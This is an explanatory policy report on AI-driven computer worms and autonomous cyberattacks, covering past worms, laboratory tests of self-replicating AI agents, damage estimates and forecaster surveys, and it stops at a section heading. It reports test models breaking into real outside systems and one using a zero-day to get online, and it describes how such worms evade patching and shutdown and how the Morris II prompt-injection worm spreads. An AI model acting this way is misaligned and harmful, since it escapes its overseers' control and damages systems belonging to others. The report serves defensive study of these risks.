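# Policy responses to AI-driven computer worms and other autonomous cyberattacks

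## What is an AI-driven worm, and how does it differ from earlier ones?

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. The first to spread across the internet was the Morris worm of 1988. Until recently, a worm's programmer generally picked one or a few methods of attack in advance, and every copy repeated them. An AI-driven worm instead uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose its attack on each machine it reaches. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto showed, on an isolated test network, that such a worm can run on a model anyone can download. This is a problem for policy because the usual ways of stopping malicious software work less well against an AI-driven worm, and one does not work at all.

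### The basic terms

One flaw in Microsoft Windows illustrates most of the vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and this one was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An exploit is a method or piece of code that uses a flaw to take control of a system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote an exploit called EternalBlue for the Windows flaw and did not tell Microsoft about the flaw for several years. During that time it was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

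In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw. From then on the flaw was a known vulnerability, meaning one that is public and can be repaired. But a patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes two delays, one while the vendor writes the patch and another before users install it. The second delay causes most of the problems in this section.

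An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The models behind ChatGPT's paid service are not open-weight, because OpenAI runs them on servers it controls and customers reach them over the internet. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and left to carry out a task of many steps. For example, a coding agent told to fix a bug will read the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Breaking into a computer involves a similar process of trial and error, which is a large part of why agents are useful for it.

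### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Within two months attackers had built two worms that used it.

WannaCry came first, on 12 May. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It spread without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link, and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack by the UK's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office.

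WannaCry did not specifically target the English health service, but it disrupted at least 80 of the service's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. In 34 of them, it locked staff out of devices. Others had not received central advice in time, so they shut down email and other systems as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

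The attack happened about two months after the patch came out. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they did. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have been patched. The National Audit Office also found that NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and that none had passed.

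A kill switch cut the outbreak short. Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page, and if it did, the copy left the files alone. About seven hours into the attack, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for a small fee, and most of the encryption stopped. It remains unclear why the check was there. Halstead and Righetti write that the code may have escaped before its developers had finished it, or that the developers may have wanted some control over the spread. They treat the check as an unforced error by the attackers, and it would be unwise to rely on future attackers making a similar mistake.

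NotPetya followed on 27 June, as part of Russia's campaign against Ukraine. It got into companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then used EternalBlue to spread inside each network. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could infect even a patched computer that shared a network with an unpatched one. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, and the rest were at firms with some connection to the country. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was infected through one computer in its Ukrainian office that had M.E.Doc installed. It lost its booking systems, and work stopped at container terminals in several countries. Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

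### Three places to stop malicious software

Defenders have usually stopped malicious software by patching the flaw it uses, taking down a central server it depends on, or getting a vendor to cut off a service the attacker needs. All three methods are less effective against an AI-driven worm running on a downloaded model, though to different degrees.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Toronto worm, argues that every earlier worm carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the holes they used was enough to interrupt its spread. This holds for most worms, though NotPetya also used stolen passwords, which patching does not block. A conventional worm with more exploits can try more attacks, but it still cannot interpret an ambiguous response or combine a clue from one machine with a password from another. A worm with a language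 model can do some of this. It examines the target, guesses at its weaknesses, tries an attack, and revises its plan if the attack fails, so patching one hole stops only the plan that relies on it.

Some of the holes are also ones no vendor can patch. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, gave the examples of a password reused across several services and a badly configured database. He also expects attackers to reach machines they used to ignore, such as a rarely used laptop in a basement, because no human has to spend time on them and each one can be used to launch the next attack.

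A vendor's announcement of a flaw has always informed attackers as well as customers, but turning the announcement into a working exploit used to take a skilled person. The Toronto prototype read public advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws published after its model's training had ended.

Patching is still useful. The prototype used no zero-days, according to the Q&A on Guan and colleagues' laboratory website. It exploited published flaws, misconfigurations and common kinds of weakness, so the machines' owners could in principle have closed every path it took. But to stop the worm, they would have to close nearly all of these paths on nearly every machine, fairly quickly. In 2017 the health service had two months and repeated warnings to install one patch, and thousands of its machines were still vulnerable.

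The second remedy, taking down a server, works because much malicious software receives commands from computers its operators control. In 2021, police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, one of the most widespread criminal malware networks of its time, though its operators later rebuilt it. WannaCry's kill switch worked similarly because every copy checked the same web address.

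The Toronto design runs its language model on machines the worm has infected, so it lacks the obvious central point it would have if it relied on a commercial AI service or a machine owned by the attacker. Language models need graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a useful speed, so the worm installs a copy of the model when it takes over a machine that has one. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as cameras, then send their questions to that machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently widespread worm may keep going after the original attacker has gone. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the same worry about small models that might copy themselves across household devices, saying there would be "no centralized point to shut off" (quoted in CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able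 to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, 2026).

In an AI-driven worm, the software does the skilled part of the attack, which used to require a human team. Other parts of the design are older. Criminals built malware networks without a central server long before language models, and WannaCry spread without instructions from anyone. One weakness is that a hijacked camera cannot run the model itself, so cutting off the GPU machines it relies on should leave it idle, at least until it can reach another GPU machine.

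The third remedy, control by the company that provides the model, is lost when an attacker downloads the model. If the attacker uses a model on the company's servers, the company can watch for abuse, refuse or limit requests, and close the account. Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who controls the computer can get around that training, and a publisher cannot recall files that people have already copied. Guan and colleagues call vendors' central controls "structurally irrelevant" here, which seems right so long as the downloaded model is good enough to carry out the attack. Before their experiment, many researchers thought that models small enough to run on a single GPU were not good enough.

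The remaining defenses are mostly ordinary network security. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists network segmentation (dividing a network so that one compromised machine can reach only a few others), cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching as measures that still block the worm's paths. Defenders may also have more time. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model queries per target and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, whereas Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. A small laboratory network is not really comparable to the open internet, and faster hardware will shorten the delay, but for now the adaptability of an AI-driven worm makes it slower to spread.

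### Things that also get called AI worms

News coverage and some research papers use "AI worm" for several different things, and different people would have to stop each one.

The best-known example is Morris II, named after the worm of 1988 and described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). It targets AI email assistants that search a user's old messages for relevant material before drafting a new one. An attacker sends an email containing text that the assistant will treat as instructions. The assistant stores the message, later retrieves it while drafting another email, and follows the instructions, which make it send the same text to a new recipient along with private information from the user's mailbox. In laboratory tests on an assistant the researchers had built and stocked with public email collections, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant.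 The researchers also built a filter that checks for suspicious similarity between the model's input and output. It caught every attack in their main test, with false alarms in 1.5% of harmless cases.

Morris II is a prompt that copies itself without ever taking control of the underlying computer. It attacks the language model, whereas an AI-driven worm uses a language model to carry out the attack. The remedy for Morris II therefore lies largely with the companies that make AI assistants, and patching Windows would not help. A later paper, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), describes similar prompts that spread between different brands of AI agent, with no human involved, through files that the agents save and later reload.

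An AI-run attack is a break-in in which AI agents do most of the work, whether or not the software copies itself. An AI-driven worm is one kind of AI-run attack. The best-documented early case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which involved no self-copying software. According to Guan and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent carried out 80–90% of the operations, and humans stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. The agent ran on Anthropic's own service, so the company could cut the attackers off.

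Halstead and Righetti study AI that helps a person write an exploit for a conventional worm. They leave out worms that can rework their own code after release, so their damage estimates do not directly describe a worm like the Toronto one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates worms that people launch on purpose from AI systems that might copy themselves on their own initiative. The Toronto worm is the first kind. Papernot stressed to AFP that a human starts it, even if it needs no one afterwards.

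### The public bodies involved

Six public bodies come up repeatedly in the response to AI-run attacks. Three are, or belong to, signals intelligence agencies, which both defend their own country's systems and break into foreign ones.

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime in the United States and warns likely victims.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US civilian government networks and advises the operators of services such as power and water.
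- The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and also secures military and intelligence networks.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defence and helps them handle serious attacks, as it did with WannaCry.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues developed RepliBench, its set of tests for whether a model can copy itself and keep running.
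- Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is that country's signals intelligence agency, and its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, advises the public, businesses and government on defence.

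## What have AI-run attacks done so far, in tests and in the world?

As of 6 December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. In tests, AI agents have taken over most of a weakly defended network and broken through a much better defended one. People are using AI agents in real attacks, and authorities in several countries reported a rise in such attacks in the autumn of 2026. The real attacks look cruder than those in the tests, but every test made the attacker's task easier in some way.

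### The Toronto experiment

The Toronto worm copied itself to an average of about 20 out of 33 machines in a week. Guan and colleagues released it on FakeCorp, a mock company network of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. They planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were known vulnerabilities, including the Windows flaw that WannaCry used, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. All came from public catalogues of weaknesses and attacks seen in real networks.

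In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm had no advance information about the network. It used an unmodified open-weight language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU.

The worm occasionally rewrote its own code after an attack failed, so the researchers could not rely on its logs. They checked each machine separately to confirm that the worm controlled it. For the same reason, they put the controls that confined the worm to the test network on the underlying servers, where the worm could not change them.

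| Stage | Average per run | Total attempts that got this far, out of 954 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | 785 |
| Took full control | 23.1 machines | 346 |
| Copied itself | 20.4 machines | 306 |

The worm took control of 70% of the network and copied itself to 62% of it. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, which does not match its own count. The worm's copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

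The worm succeeded in 36% of its 954 attempts to take over a machine. The paper reports a 44% success rate, but that counts only the attempts in which the worm had already found the right weakness. Attempts usually failed because the model chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in writing the code. It did best against Linux machines and common network services, and worse against websites and Windows.

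The worm spread anyway because other copies tried the same machine again. On a network that nobody is watching, failing two times out of three only slows an attacker down. The failure rate will probably also fall, since language models have been getting better at writing correct code and the one used here dates from 2025.

On the three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had given it publicly available instructions for two of these flaws, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those. The worm was adapting other people's work rather than discovering flaws itself, but Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks also use flaws that are already public.

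### How far the Toronto result carries over to real networks

FakeCorp was a much easier target than a real company. Every machine had a weakness, and the network was flat, so every machine could reach every other one. It had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. In a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many well-maintained ones and keep spreading while defenders responded. Guan and colleagues say their experiment measured neither ability.

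The researchers also left out features that would help the worm hide. This probably did not lower the infection figures by much, because the test network had no defenders. Hiding would matter more against a working security team, but nobody has yet tested this worm against one.

Another limitation is that the main runs did not require the worm to run on stolen computing power, as it is claimed to do. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of FakeCorp at once, so they served the language model to all the copies from a shared pool. They tested the theft of computing power separately, on machines with their own GPUs, and the worm got itself and its model running in 22 of 32 attempts. That is good evidence that the worm can steal computing power, but the researchers have not reported a week-long run in which it depended entirely on captured machines. They acknowledge that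 the speeds in the main runs may be optimistic.

Those speeds were already low, at about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate, then levelled off as the easier targets ran out. A worm on the open internet is dangerous largely because its spread accelerates as each newly infected machine attacks others. There was no clear acceleration in FakeCorp, though a network of 33 machines may be too small for it to appear.

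Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success with such a small model mainly to the software around the model, which feeds it relevant information and keeps it on task. If they are right, a developer who tests a model without such software will underestimate what it can do. Outsiders cannot easily check their explanation because the team withheld the key parts of the software after consulting the university and several Canadian government bodies.

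Guan and colleagues also cite a test of ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents, on a live company-scale network. It outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The test is evidence that agents can find ways into real networks, but not that a worm could survive in one, because ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not copy itself.

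### Can a model copy itself to another machine?

A month before the Toronto paper, on 7 May 2026, Palisade Research published tests of this step. An agent had to break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, transfer a language model's files and start a working copy, which could then attack another machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%.

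The Qwen result is the most relevant to worms because Qwen is an open-weight model, while Claude Opus runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. An older Qwen model succeeded in only 6–19% of attempts, even though it has more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The newer model's smaller size also makes it much easier to fit on a hacked machine.

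The conditions again favoured the attacker. As the website Live in the Future notes, every target ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed, and every target had a GPU able to run a model. Palisade told the agents to replicate, and the test software approved their commands automatically. The instruction to replicate seriously limits what the test can show about whether an AI system would escape on its own initiative. It matters much less for worms, because a criminal would give the same instruction.

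### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

The Toronto worm needs machines with GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead. The study, carried out at Anthropic and published on 12 October 2026, combines several experiments, none of which shows the whole process.

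In one hardware test, researchers divided a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked, but very slowly. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second, which is roughly 1,000 words an hour. The Toronto worm made hundreds of model queries for each target, which could take days at that rate. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment showed only that the hardware can run such a model.

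In another experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. The programmers of older malicious software, by contrast, had to prepare for each type of device in advance.

The test that came closest to a worm used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed the worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row.

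When each copy of the small models left notes for the next, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that improved this way would be harder to assess from its first few infections.

Critics objected mainly to how much the researchers had simplified the worm test. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, critics complained that the worm could enter the target machines without a password or login, that it had direct orders to copy itself, and that it relied on the researchers' software to start the AI programs. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

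The most important of these simplifications is that the machines were open, so the test provides little evidence about breaking in, the step where the Toronto worm failed most often. Zhou and Freeman were mostly interested in what happens after a break-in, and many cheap devices are badly secured. But a worm has to break in as well as carry out the steps that follow, and nobody has shown a small model doing both on household devices.

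Critics also complained that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 directed the attack from outside and installed a different model, with only 8 billion parameters, on the eight machines, so strictly speaking no model copied itself. If defenders had cut off GLM-5.2, the installed models probably could not have continued the attack, given how small models performed in the same study.

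Zhou and Freeman forecast when that will change. They measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and estimated that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. They wrote that small models that can copy themselves "may be possible soon after". The phrase "months away" in the news coverage comes from this forecast, which assumes that progress continues at its past rate and that doing well on the simplified tests translates into spreading across real devices. The second assumption seems much shakier than the first.

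Even if the forecast is right, Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Its computing power would also be modest. 华尔街见闻 reports their calculation for Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million members at its peak. If every 15 devices together ran one copy of a model, a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with the combined output of about 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. An attacker could rent that much computing power fairly easily, so the advantage of the TV boxes would be that they are widely scattered.

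### The UK's hardest simulated network

The Toronto, Palisade and Anthropic tests all used easy targets. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes Zero Energy, the institute's most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) so far. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted by the designers for the model to find.

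According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break through the range without human help.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
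| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested ideas about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

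Progress has been very fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older range called The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute's April results show that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Less than eight months later, two models succeeded in every attempt on a network with stronger defences.

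The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may be the biggest difference from a real company's network. An agent that works for 15 hours and runs many experiments gives a good security team many chances to notice it. Zero Energy gives strong evidence that these models can find a way through a carefully built network, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while someone was trying to stop them.

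The models in these attacks ran on a company's servers and had no need to copy themselves, so the attacks were not worms. They are relevant to worms because open-weight models, which can be downloaded, tend to reach the same abilities later. In 2025 the institute's internal evaluations put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and the gap later narrowed. If a lag of 6 to 10 months still applied, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, between May and September 2027. This estimate is rough, because the institute warned that its comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the larger jumps of 2026. A worm would also need a model small enough to run on the machines it captured, and the first open-weight model to reach this level might be too big.

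### Tests that reached real systems

Some AI agents have broken into real systems by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised outside systems during testing (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a separate incident at OpenAI, a model used a zero-day vulnerability to get onto the internet.

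No attacker was behind these incidents, and both companies were testing models without the extra safeguards they add for the public. But the systems that Anthropic's models compromised belonged to outsiders, and nobody had planted weaknesses in them for a test. The incidents are therefore some evidence that agents can break into systems that researchers haven't set up for them.

### Real attacks in autumn 2026

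Criminals and spies have deliberately used AI agents in attacks since at least 2025, the year of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

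The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel, but said that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the Toronto experiment quite well, since the worm there also used weaknesses that the owners could have fixed, and much of its success came from repeated attempts. It does not fit Zero Energy, where the models got through a network that followed good practice in many respects. The likely explanation is that most attackers lack access to models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, or do not need them while so many easier targets remain.

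Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Allowing for the shorter period, that is at least an eightfold increase. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure covers all unauthorised access, so the whole increase can't be attributed to AI agents. The figure also counts reports rather than attacks, and a single flaw in a popular product could lead hundreds of organisations to report at once.

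Switzerland's figure is much smaller, at five confirmed cases. The gap doesn't show that Japan has a far worse problem, because Japan's figure covers every reported breach of a certain type and Switzerland's covers only confirmed cases. Confirmation is difficult because a break-in with a stolen password leaves much the same traces whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model used it. Investigators can be more certain when they recover the attacker's tools, or when an AI company finds the activity in its own records, as Anthropic did in 2025. But attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave no such records with a company. Confirmed counts are therefore probably too low, and counts based on suspicion may well be too high.

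### How these attacks differ from a worm

In the attacks the NCSC described, people use AI to do more hacking than they could alone, and they still have to supply the computing power or pay for access to a model. Seizing their equipment or closing their accounts should therefore stop the attacks, but those measures would not work against an AI-driven worm.

The attacks can still be very large without a worm. One group can direct agents at thousands of organisations at once, and on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world. A hospital that has lost its records is little affected by whether the software came from an attacker's server or a nearby infected computer, but the source matters a great deal to the people trying to stop the campaign, because an attacker's server is something they can find.

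An AI-driven worm could conceivably be spreading already without anyone having recognised it. A small outbreak inside one poorly monitored network might look like an ordinary intrusion. A large one would be harder to miss, because a worm of the Toronto type has to copy a language model, usually many gigabytes of files, onto some of its victims' machines and then keep their GPUs busy for days. Security agencies and companies have been looking closely at AI-run attacks since September, so they would probably have noticed an outbreak on the scale of WannaCry.

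## How much damage could an AI-driven worm do?

The most detailed estimate so far comes from Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. They think a severe worm could cost the world economy roughly $10 billion to $150 billion. They also estimate that AI able to write the most powerful exploits would add about $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage, which is the chance of an attack in a given year multiplied by its cost. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack counts as $2 billion.

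These figures are for a conventional worm written with AI's help. A worm that adapts as it spreads, like the Toronto worm, could do more or less damage.

### What past worms cost

Estimates of future damage start from weak figures for the damage past worms caused. The best evidence on NotPetya is a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti examine at length. They added up the $1.8 billion in losses that eight firms outside Ukraine had reported. Crosignani and colleagues then compared those firms' customers with similar companies and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion. The total could be too high because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out governments and everything in Ukraine, where most of the infections were.

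A cruder method, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust this method less and estimate the damage at about $10 billion. Guan and colleagues put it at over $10 billion, but their figure comes from Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, and no calculation behind it is public.

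The evidence on WannaCry's cost is weaker. One study put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, while the UK's health department estimated £92 million for the health service. If the worm hurt the world economy in proportion, global losses would be $4.4 billion based on the first estimate and $68 billion based on the second. Halstead and Righetti use a range of $1 billion to $4 billion and say they have less confidence in it than in their NotPetya estimate.

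Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya spread only inside the networks of organisations that used one Ukrainian accounting program. Halstead and Righetti calculate but reject a figure of $3.9 trillion for the damage WannaCry could have done. It assumes that the worm kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours, reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers, and had the same cost per computer. Defenders would have disconnected and patched machines long before then. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may also have stopped work already, so losing the rest adds less damage.

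They give more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. They use these scenarios to set a rough upper limit of $150 billion on the damage from a worm released today.

### Elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is the exploit. They define an "elite exploit" as one that meets four conditions:

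- It works without the victim clicking or opening anything.
- It lets the attacker run code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's control.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

EternalBlue, the leaked NSA exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, met all four.

Their main evidence is the history of worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Then Microsoft and others introduced better email filters and automatic patching, and worms released by individuals largely disappeared from the record. Since 2009, only WannaCry and NotPetya have reached a comparable scale, and both appeared within about two months of the leak.

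Prices also suggest that elite exploits are hard to make. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, usually to sell it on to a government. If ordinary hackers could write them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

The same history shows that the rest of the worm is hard to build too. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue for free, but the two worms that did serious damage came from North Korea and Russia. Plenty of lone hackers would presumably have liked to build one, but apparently none managed it in the few months before most computers had the patch.

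Halstead and Righetti also roughly guess that one to five people spent about a year on EternalBlue (12 to 60 person-months) and that WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months. The ranges overlap, but the middle value for EternalBlue is three times the one for WannaCry. So the exploit was probably the harder part, but by less than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

### The risk model

The model divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that an attacker can build the worm by the chance that at least one attacker is willing to release it, and by the damage the worm would do. The model splits the ability to build the worm into two parts, writing the elite exploit and doing everything else.

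This table uses the authors' own median estimates, with no further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Attacker | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
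| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Lone professionals are very willing to attack but almost never capable of it, so they add almost nothing to the expected damage. The chance of an attack by one is 0.1% × 8% × 85%, or about one in 15,000 per year. If the attack did $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be about $680,000 a year.

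For the AI case, Halstead and Righetti assume that the best AI models enable 25% of these hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. The calculation becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7% per year. Changing only the first factor raises the expected damage 250-fold, to $170 million.

The model calculates the chance of at least one attack by multiplying together each class's chance of not attacking and subtracting the result from one. With the figures in the table, that chance is 4.2% per year. Changing only the lone professionals' figure raises it to 5.8%, which adds about $160 million a year in expected damage if an attack costs $10 billion, or $2.4 billion if it costs $150 billion. The full model also re-estimates the other classes' figures to account for AI's help to them and draws each input from a wide range, and it gives the higher figure of roughly $1 billion to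 $10 billion.

The model's estimate could easily be too low, because the multiplication is only right if there is a single willing attacker in the class. If ten willing professionals each had a 2% chance (25% × 8%) of being able to build the worm, the chance that at least one could build it would be about 18%. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 hackers in this class, and Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers as a separate input.

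The 8% figure is also doubtful, because an AI that can write elite exploits can probably help with the rest of the worm. If it were 50%, the annual chance of an attack by a lone professional would rise from 1.7% to about 11%.

On the other hand, the model assumes that AI does not help defenders. In practice, software companies would use the same AI models to find and repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a more capable AI model is released, because AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up users installing the patches. They consider the long-run effect unclear.

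### What experts and forecasters expected

The authors also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' estimates. They were paid about $700 on average.

Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second in December 2025 and January 2026. The first wave included direct questions about worm damage in 2026, both without further AI progress and in the AI case described above.

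| Median answer for 2026 | Experts, no AI progress | Experts, AI case | Superforecasters, no AI progress | Superforecasters, AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Experts and superforecasters both thought that the AI capability would multiply the risk by about three to five. They agreed much less about where the risk would come from. The median superforecaster gave a 90% chance that any team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to release such a worm, compared with 60% from the median expert and 4% from the authors, who think criminal gangs avoid attacks big enough to provoke governments into acting against them. Experts gave a 35% chance that one of the most capable states would be willing,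 compared with 5% from superforecasters and 3% from the authors.

Halstead and Righetti themselves find the forecasts of damage without AI progress implausible. Damage from WannaCry and NotPetya together averages roughly $1 billion a year since 2009, about a tenth of what respondents expected. Small chances of extreme damage probably explain much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage. People are not good at telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, which would add only a tenth as much.

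The answers are also inconsistent. Putting the experts' median answers into the table above gives a 38% chance of a major worm each year without any AI progress, and the superforecasters' answers give 26%. Both are far above the same groups' direct estimates for a $10 billion worm, partly because the direct question set a higher bar for damage. But there were two such worms between 2009 and 2025, or about a 13% chance per year, so the component answers look too high. The second wave had only four experts, so one or two unusual answers could have shifted the median a lot.

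### How respondents rated safeguards and a head start

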